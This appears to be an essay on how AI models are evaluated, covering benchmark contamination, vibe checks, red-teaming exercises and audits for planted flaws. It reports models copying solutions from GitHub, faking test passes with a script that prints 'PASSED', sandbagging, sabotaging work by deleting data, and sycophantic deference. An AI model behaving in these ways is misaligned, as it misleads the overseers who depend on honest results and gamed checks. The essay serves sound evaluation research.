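Contamination seems widespread. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) found clear evidence of leakage for more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified problems in every model it tested, and each model could recall parts of the fix or the tests for more than 18%. The effect on scores is smaller but still matters. When *BenchChecker* (2026) excluded contaminated problems, the ten leading entries lost up to 11.8% of their score. The drop was over 20% on bugs that take one to four hours to fix and under 10% on quicker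 ones, so models may rely on memory most when a problem is hard. On Multi-SWE-bench, which covers more programming languages, the overall drop was up to 55.9%.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026, but later withdrew its support. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

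*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which presents a revised version of the benchmark, reports that one leading model had copied the reference solution from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The paper also shows that a program could get full marks under the old set-up without fixing anything, by replacing the software that ran the tests with a script that printed "PASSED".

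Keeping tasks private makes it harder for developers to train on them. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) has experts write new tasks for code they know well, and withholds 76 of its 100 tasks. A question that a prober invents on the spot is similarly protected, because no developer can have trained on it. Developers can train on famous questions such as Willison's pelican, and Kuber complains in *Recreating Minecraft is Not a Benchmark* that the same few dominate every launch day.

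Developers can also game a vibe check without knowing any of the questions, because a pleasant manner helps with all of them. The GPT-4o update won over its A/B testers in much this way, although it made some of the experts uneasy. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis suspects that a more appealing personality makes a model feel smarter, and describes being impressed by an AI research tool's summaries until their weaknesses became familiar.

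### Cost and comparison over time

Good benchmarks take a lot of work to build and maintain. Revising SWE-Bench Pro took 23 engineers a total of 404 hours, and they repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. Once that work is done, testing another model takes mostly computing time. A vibe check takes little work to start, but experts have to spend the same hours again for every model.

Small home-made tests take little labour, but running them enough times can be expensive. Luu tested whether instructing a model to reply very tersely saved money. After two runs each, the average cost was $12.45 with the instruction and $40.38 without it. After 50 runs each, the averages were $17.97 and $24.21, so most of the apparent saving was luck. The 100 runs cost about $2,100.

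Fixed tests are worth using despite these drawbacks mainly because they can show whether a model has changed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT models on 14 scenarios of 20 turns each, and two people graded how the models handled matters such as delusion and sycophancy. When the same API service was tested again two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed. Someone relying on memory of earlier conversations might have noticed a difference, but could not have ruled out that they had asked different questions or become harder to impress.

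Fixed tests no longer distinguish the strongest models once those models solve nearly every task. On the revised SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of 642 tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1%, a difference of two tasks. The benchmark still separates weaker models. Dan and colleagues added a set of 51 harder tasks, but Opus 5 already solves 98% of those. Scores on the repaired tasks also aren't comparable with scores on the old ones.

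### Whether only months of use can settle it

In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, the software blogger Goedecke argues that neither benchmark scores nor vibe checks are good enough for judging new models. Real problems need more context than a test can supply, and every major laboratory releases its models with some impressive scores. He thinks vibe checks don't work much better. Strong models sometimes fail trick questions for no obvious reason, and drawings, such as a pelican riding a bicycle, are hard to compare. If one model puts the pelican's feet on the pedals and another adds spokes to the wheels, it is unclear which drawing is better. A general feeling that a model is clever may mean something, but it is easy to fool yourself.

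The remaining option is to test the model on your own work. Goedecke says this is slow because you can't judge the model's solution without engaging with the problem yourself. His example is GPT-5, which had a poor reception at launch. Three months later he considered it very strong at using tools to carry out coding tasks step by step, and its derivative GPT-5-Codex had become his favourite for such work.

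Luu's experience supports part of this. Claude Opus did better than GPT on the small board-game test, but the order reversed when Luu worked with each model on a much stronger game-playing program, even though this longer job seemed to require the same skill. Opus kept inventing bad explanations, and GPT needed less correction.

But judging a model over months of use also has problems. The user learns to write better prompts, the developer updates the software around the model, and nobody repeats the same work with a different model for comparison. GPT-5-Codex was also a later model than the one people disliked at launch, so Goedecke's change of mind may partly reflect a better product. By the time someone reaches a verdict like his, many users will have moved on to another model.

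He is probably right that it takes months to judge whether a model is good overall at long, difficult work, but narrower claims can be tested faster. A tester can find out in an afternoon whether a model exceeds word limits or drops correct answers, and those findings may be enough to rule it out for a particular job.

Users can also shorten the wait by saving past work to use as tests. *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*, a 2025 post by the blogger ezyang, recommends turning problems from everyday coding into a small private test, which takes little extra effort. Goedecke's complaint that tests lack context applies less here, because the user has the context and has already solved the problem. The company Every similarly had a new model edit 20 old drafts.

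Goedecke also argues that people stop noticing improvements once a model surpasses them. A weak chess player loses to both a 1980s chess engine and a modern one, and can't feel the difference. This is a serious problem for vibe checks and a good argument for benchmarks, since even a beginner can tell which engine is better by counting wins. But counting doesn't help with work that has no clear winner, such as a legal argument or a research plan.

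### From a hunch to a fixed test

After the GPT-4o release, OpenAI decided to add sycophancy tests, turning a qualitative warning into a benchmark. The leap-year tester can do the same on a small scale. The tester's record already contains 50 factual questions, a fixed objection and a rule for judging replies. To reuse them on every new model, the tester has to remove the parts that depend on a person.

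A script can do this through the API, using the earlier set-up in which half the conversations already contain a correct answer and half a wrong one. After the objection, it prompts the model for a final answer in a few words and checks it against an answer key. Two runs of each kind per question make 200 conversations, which take minutes to run.

The test includes wrong answers because a model that never changes its answers would get a perfect score on a test with only correct ones. If *w* is the share of wrong answers that the model drops and *c* is the share of correct answers that it drops, a useful score is *w* − *c*. A model that drops only wrong answers, and all of them, scores 1. A model that drops every answer scores 0, and so does one that drops none. Suppose that model A drops 5% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, while model B drops 20% and 90%. Model A looks better if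 the tester reports only *c*, but it scores 0.05 against 0.70 for model B. The tester should also publish both shares, because a user who cannot check answers may still prefer model A.

Turning a probe into a benchmark loses some of what the tester originally noticed. Asking for a short final answer lets a script grade it, but forces a model to choose when it might have hedged, and the apology that first caught the tester's attention no longer affects the score. The model also has to defend answers it didn't write, which it may abandon more easily than its own. The script can't follow up on a strange reply, and a new model that keeps every correct answer but starts praising the user's questions would still get a perfect score.

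The test's name matters for the same reason. "Sycophancy score" would greatly overstate what the test measures, because the GPT-4o update encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, and a model could do both and still keep its correct answer about 1900. A clumsier but accurate name is "Drops correct answers after an unexplained objection".

The script frees the tester to spend the session on things the test doesn't cover. An unexpected score suggests where to start, as the 31 nearly impossible problems did for OpenAI. If the next version gives up none of its correct answers, the tester should read some of the transcripts and then try the same objection halfway through a long conversation about something else.

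## Comparison with structured red-teaming

Structured red-teaming can guide testers who return from a fixed script to open-ended conversation. Organisers pick the testers, assign their targets and define failure before testing begins. Readers of the results then know which areas the testers examined, which they rarely learn from a vibe check.

### Generated instructions and matched raters

Google DeepMind's STAR project collected its data in January 2024. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, wanted to fix a weakness of open-ended exercises, in which people drift towards familiar subjects and easy failures, so that many of them find the same thing. STAR's software wrote a separate instruction for each conversation by filling in a template with random values for up to five parameters. The leap-year tester could do something similar:

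| Parameter | In STAR | For the leap-year test |
|---|---|---|
| Rule to break | One rule from a safety policy, such as the rule on hate speech | Keep a correct answer unless the user gives a reason to change it |
| Pressure | Low, medium or high | One, two or three objections |
| Use case | For example, information search or entertainment | Homework or spreadsheet work |
| Topic | The tester's choice, made before the conversation starts | Assigned from a list, such as dates, tax or medicine |
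| Group | The race, gender or both that the tester targets, for hate speech and stereotypes only | Who the user claims to be, such as a pupil or a professor |

Because the combinations are random, a tester can later make unplanned comparisons. In 300 conversations with three levels of pressure and five topics, each level gets about 100 conversations and each topic about 60. Each combination of the two gets only about 20, so a claim that the model gives way specifically on tax under heavy pressure would need more data.

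In STAR, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with one of Google's own models, averaging 16 turns each. Two raters judged every conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings in writing. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both explanations, then added and explained their own rating. Medical professionals rated the medical conversations, and fact-checkers rated those about public affairs. When the target was a demographic group, members of that group did the rating.

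Weidinger and colleagues also collected some ratings from outsiders to see whether this matching mattered. Members of the targeted group found a breach of the hate speech rule in 50% of cases and outsiders in 41%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The combined figure for outsiders is unreliable because it is 30% in the text and 39% in the table, and neither matches the table's 41% for each rule separately. Matching the attackers to the targeted group made no significant difference to their success.

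The written reasons suggest that the two sets of raters applied different standards. Group members more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudice. Someone who wants to know whether a model insults a group has good reason to ask the group's members, but the resulting failure rate depends partly on that choice of raters.

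Even with all this preparation, agreement between raters was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50). Raters disagreed about whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rule. Some blamed the tester rather than the model when the tester had pushed hard for a bad answer. A rater in the leap-year example could likewise excuse a model that gave in only after the tenth objection, unless the instructions covered that case.

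To check coverage, the researchers took up to 4,000 conversations from each of four sources: STAR, two exercises with looser instructions, and real use that people had flagged as unsatisfactory. They grouped the conversations into 20 clusters by similarity. STAR's biggest clusters concerned race and gender, as its instructions were meant to ensure, and its conversations looked no more concentrated than the others. The looser exercises also produced concentrations, one around requests for help with malicious acts and the other around passwords and personal data. Open instructions evidently don't guarantee a wide search, although the exercises also differed in other ways.

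In the same data, advice and recommendations made up 30% of the real conversations that users had flagged, but under 2% of the conversations in each of the three red-teaming exercises. Users flag answers for many reasons besides harm, so this difference isn't purely a gap in safety testing. But organisers who think mainly about hostile users may never assign testers to look for bad advice to a trusting user, the kind of failure that the leap-year tester worries about. Weidinger and colleagues also accept that specialists may find it harder to use their expertise under tight instructions, and suggest giving them the instructions as starting points.

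The model in that study is long out of date, and software now conducts many such conversations. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in 2025, turns a short written instruction into a whole conversation with the target model and scores the result. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, used an internal version of Petri to produce about 2,100 conversations from about 700 instructions. STAR stopped at five parameters because people can keep only so much in mind, a limit that matters less for software. But software is less able to replace raters chosen for their own experience of prejudice.

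### Flaw reports at DEF CON

Generative Red Team 2, an event at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, let participants choose their targets but held them to strict standards of evidence. They tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with a separate safety filter. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) defines a flaw as behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and limits. The organisers deliberately made the model's documentation too ambitious so that participants would have many claims to disprove. Over two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a possible $10,000.

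The judges asked whether each report was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether the behaviour contradicted the documentation. Software logged every prompt and reply, so nobody could hide runs in which the model behaved well. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match the logged data.

The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because the report showed a known type of failure once without showing a systematic flaw. Many participants came from computer security, where one working break-in is enough to prove a weakness. Because a model's answers vary, a single failure doesn't establish a systematic flaw, so the leap-year tester's single apology would have failed. The later comparison of objections with neutral requests would have had a much better chance, but only if the documentation stated that the model keeps correct answers, because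 otherwise the behaviour would not count as a flaw.

During the first day, the judges changed the rules to pay $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then sent in many single prompts that got past the safety filter, and by the end of the day the judges had stopped paying $50 for those. One security engineer found both the original standard and the later restriction frustrating, but he learned to build fuller cases and left with $2,350, nearly a third of the money paid out. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the small early payments.

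That was probably good teaching, but it makes the results harder to use as a measurement. The same report could have earned $50 on the first afternoon and nothing the next morning. The judges also came mostly from the Allen Institute and its partner in OLMo's safety programme, so the people responsible for the model ruled on complaints about it. McGregor and colleagues don't report how often two judges would have reached the same verdict. They say the most useful missing feature was a way for participants to label each output themselves, for example as safe or unsafe. Without labels, participants could only describe the failure rate in prose.

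Some reports turned out to be about the set-up. While reading them, the judges discovered that the event's connection between OLMo and the filter was more permissive than they had expected, a detail participants could not see. A policy researcher also noticed that the documentation seemed to support legal advice, and showed that the model readily gave it, sometimes with invented material. The judges then changed the documentation to exclude legal advice. This helped careful users but left the model just as likely to invent a court case. A report on a fixed flaw should therefore state whether the developer changed the model or only its documentation.

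### Different exercises under one name

People who do red-teaming for a living disagree about what it is. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews, averaging 46 minutes, with 15 people involved in red-teaming in China. Those at outsourcing firms saw themselves as stand-ins for hostile hackers. Some at technology companies described a broader assessment of how systems and users react, and a risk-management expert compared the work to content moderation. Their answers about whom the testing protected ranged from teenagers to the customers of one shopping site.

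Assigned scopes could be very narrow. One participant worked in a team of four at a social media company, where each person monitored a list of keywords and team discussions stayed within those lists. Another said that managers ordered an attack stopped because they wanted the defending team to win. Ren and colleagues also point out that publishing red-teamers' findings could damage a company's reputation. A clean result can therefore mean that the model behaved well, that the keywords missed the problem or that someone stopped the test. The interviews can't show how common such interference is, because the researchers recruited some participants through others, and more than half had less than a year's experience.

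Reusable test sets also differ in how they define harm. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or use collections of hostile prompts. The interviewees' professional backgrounds influenced whether they treated red-teaming as exploration or as a classification task. In a comparison of four widely used collections, one defined harm by people's preferences between answers, another by whether the model broke its safety constraints, a third by whether an attempt to get past the safeguards succeeded, and the fourth by a standard list of harms. The researchers argue that practitioners tend to overlook who the user is, the context of use, and harm that builds up over several turns. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 caused this kind of harm among ordinary users.

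A model's score can depend on the scorer, even when the prompts and replies are the same. Automated scanners send a model a large set of hostile prompts and report the share that succeed. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 25 categories of prompt from Garak, a popular free scanner. It compared Garak's own scoring, which mostly looks for fixed words or patterns, with a language model's verdicts on the same replies. The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. Reported success rates could vary by up to 33% in either direction depending on the evaluator.

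The figure of 22 out of 25 is less alarming than it sounds, because many pairs of human raters would disagree on more than 5% of replies, and disagreements in opposite directions can cancel out and leave the overall rate unchanged. The six categories with majority disagreement are a serious problem, because the two methods can hardly be measuring the same thing. For example, if a script for the leap-year test counted any reply containing "sorry" as giving way, it would count "Sorry, but 1900 was not a leap year" as a failure and miss a reply that did give way, such as "Good catch, it was." Thousands of runs would make the reported rate precise, but the script could still have misclassified most of them.

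### Searching for planted flaws

None of this shows whether skilled testers find the faults that exist, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults. Researchers therefore plant a fault and ask people who don't know what it is to look for it. In a 2025 study by Samuel Marks and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, four teams examined a model with a hidden goal of exploiting errors in the scoring system used to train it. Three teams found the goal. The team that failed could only talk to the model, while the others also had its weights and training data. Most expert probers can also only talk to the model, but one failure isn't enough to tell whether access, skill or luck made the difference. With four teams, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 30% to 95%.

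In December 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, reported a harder game. A team of three or four people received five models, of which two were sandbagging (hiding what they could do) and three were harmless. The team had 160 person-hours for a first attempt and relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. It classified one model correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and judged one of the sandbagging models to be the only one fit for release.

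In a second phase, with 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models further, the team got two right out of five. Guessing by coin toss would get one or none right about 19% of the time, so the first score doesn't prove that the team was worse than chance, but it shows that 160 hours of skilled work can end in a confident mistake. The opposing team had given two of the harmless models odd habits, such as switching languages mid-answer, which helped make the team suspect them. An expert prober may likewise suspect a new model only because its style is unfamiliar.

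The January 2026 study by Treutlein and colleagues had a very different result. It used three models that sabotaged work for Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and two harmless ones. One researcher, who does this job in Anthropic's real audits, identified all five correctly in two hours using the automated auditor's output. Random guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time.

The contrast arises because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained their saboteurs to hide, and some even stated in their reasoning that they meant to do harm, whereas in the sandbagging game one team was trying to defeat the other. Conversation and close reading seem to work well on visible faults but poorly on faults designed to escape them. The leap-year fault is probably visible, since a model that tends to agree has no need to conceal it.

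Results for a planted version of that fault are less encouraging. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 models by planting 14 behaviours in four ways each, including deference to users who are wrong. An automated investigator, running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could set the system prompt and converse freely with each model. It identified the deference in only 17 of 64 runs. When it could also read summaries of conversations that Petri had produced, it succeeded in 41. The researchers think Petri helps with behaviours that appear over several turns and that single questions reveal only occasionally. A tester who asks only one question may therefore never see the model change its answer.

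The extra material sometimes hurt the investigator's performance. With the summaries, its success on a model that withheld information to protect animals fell from 60 of 64 runs to 37. It asked the model fewer questions of its own, and many of those pursued theories from the summaries. In another case, the summaries clearly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the investigator reported sycophancy. People who read other reviews before trying a new model run a similar risk.

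### Why planted flaws may be easier or harder to find

Players in these games usually know that there may be something to find, and often roughly what kind of thing, whereas a launch-day tester does not. Planting a fault also tends to change a model in a narrow way that leaves traces. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may make their models easier to audit than ones whose faults developed more diffusely in ordinary training. Their investigator could also submit ten guesses and succeed if one was right, which would be too lenient a standard for a review.

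Other features make planted faults harder to find. Researchers often train the model to deny the behaviour, and Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to underperform doesn't need to reason about doing so, so its written reasoning doesn't reveal it. With a natural fault, there may also be millions of users who could expose it. Sometimes the planted fault is barely present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 models from the AuditBench collection against criteria registered in advance. Only seven showed their planted behaviour in more than half of their replies to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model, as the criteria required. An auditor who didn't find the fault in one of the other six may have described the model fairly accurately.

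Results also depend on the scoring rule. *Distill to Detect* (2026) counts a search as successful only if the final report names the specific hidden preference, such as a liking for owls, so concluding that the model "seems biased" is a miss. The OpenAI testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off would have scored nothing under this rule, but might have received credit for a warning under a looser one. A strict rule is therefore more suitable for a game with a known answer than for a real launch.

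Success rates also mean little without a count of false alarms. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an automated auditor read answers from a model with no planted behaviour and had to describe a hidden quirk or conclude that there was none. For two of the prompts used to question the model, the auditor correctly concluded that there was none only 49% and 53% of the time. When a prompt forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor rarely reached that conclusion. Most of the false findings were vague, harmless-sounding goals that would fit almost any model.

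### People and automated auditors

Few studies have set people and software the same task. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an automated investigator, from July 2025, that played the game Marks and colleagues had given to human teams. It could examine the model's internal activity and search its training data, which proved key to winning. It found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, while three of the four human teams found it. The investigator tended to stick to an early theory. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%.

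The comparison favors the software in one way, because Anthropic had developed it on the same game. The comparison is also out of date, since models have improved greatly since mid-2025. The software's clearest advantage is that it can repeat the game. A human team can't play again once it knows the answer, so its reliability can rarely be measured. Researchers can run the software hundreds of times from the same starting point, then change one tool and see whether it helps.

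In the sabotage study, the automated auditor working alone singled out only one of the three saboteurs in its overall report and scores. It had produced clear evidence against the other two, and it nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations. That evidence disappeared when the software averaged the scores and summarised thousands of conversations, many of which contained milder misbehaviour. If 20 conversations out of 2,100 score 9 for bad behaviour and the rest score 2, the average rises only from 2 to about 2.07. The human researcher sorted the conversations by score and read the worst ones.

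This is good evidence that a person adds something to the software, but not that a person would do better alone. Without the 2,100 conversations, the researcher would have had to think of the right situations and hold the conversations himself within two hours. Anthropic's earlier work has the same division of labour. Another of its agents exposed seven of ten planted behaviours, but only by producing a large number of suspicious transcripts for someone to read. Of the 15 practitioners Ren and colleagues interviewed, 11 had high hopes for automation but did not rely on the available tools, which they found poorly suited to their needs.

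Automated auditors need the same scrutiny as human ones. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), which included audits for sycophancy in its tests, reports that what an auditor draws out of a model can depend on the background material given to the auditor.

A tester can use the planted-flaw method to check their own skill. Before each of ten sessions, a colleague tosses a coin. On heads, the colleague adds a hidden system prompt that gives the model a fault, such as dropping correct answers after an objection or inventing sources. On tails, the hidden prompt adds only a harmless oddity, such as overusing semicolons. The fault must change between sessions so that the tester doesn't learn what to look for. After 20 minutes, the tester must name the fault or declare that there is none. A high score is unlikely to be luck, since guessing only whether a fault was present would give at least nine correct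 answers out of ten about 1% of the time. A model following an instruction may show its fault more consistently than one with a natural weakness, so a tester who scores well might still miss subtler faults. A low score is a good reason to put less trust in a session where the tester found nothing wrong.
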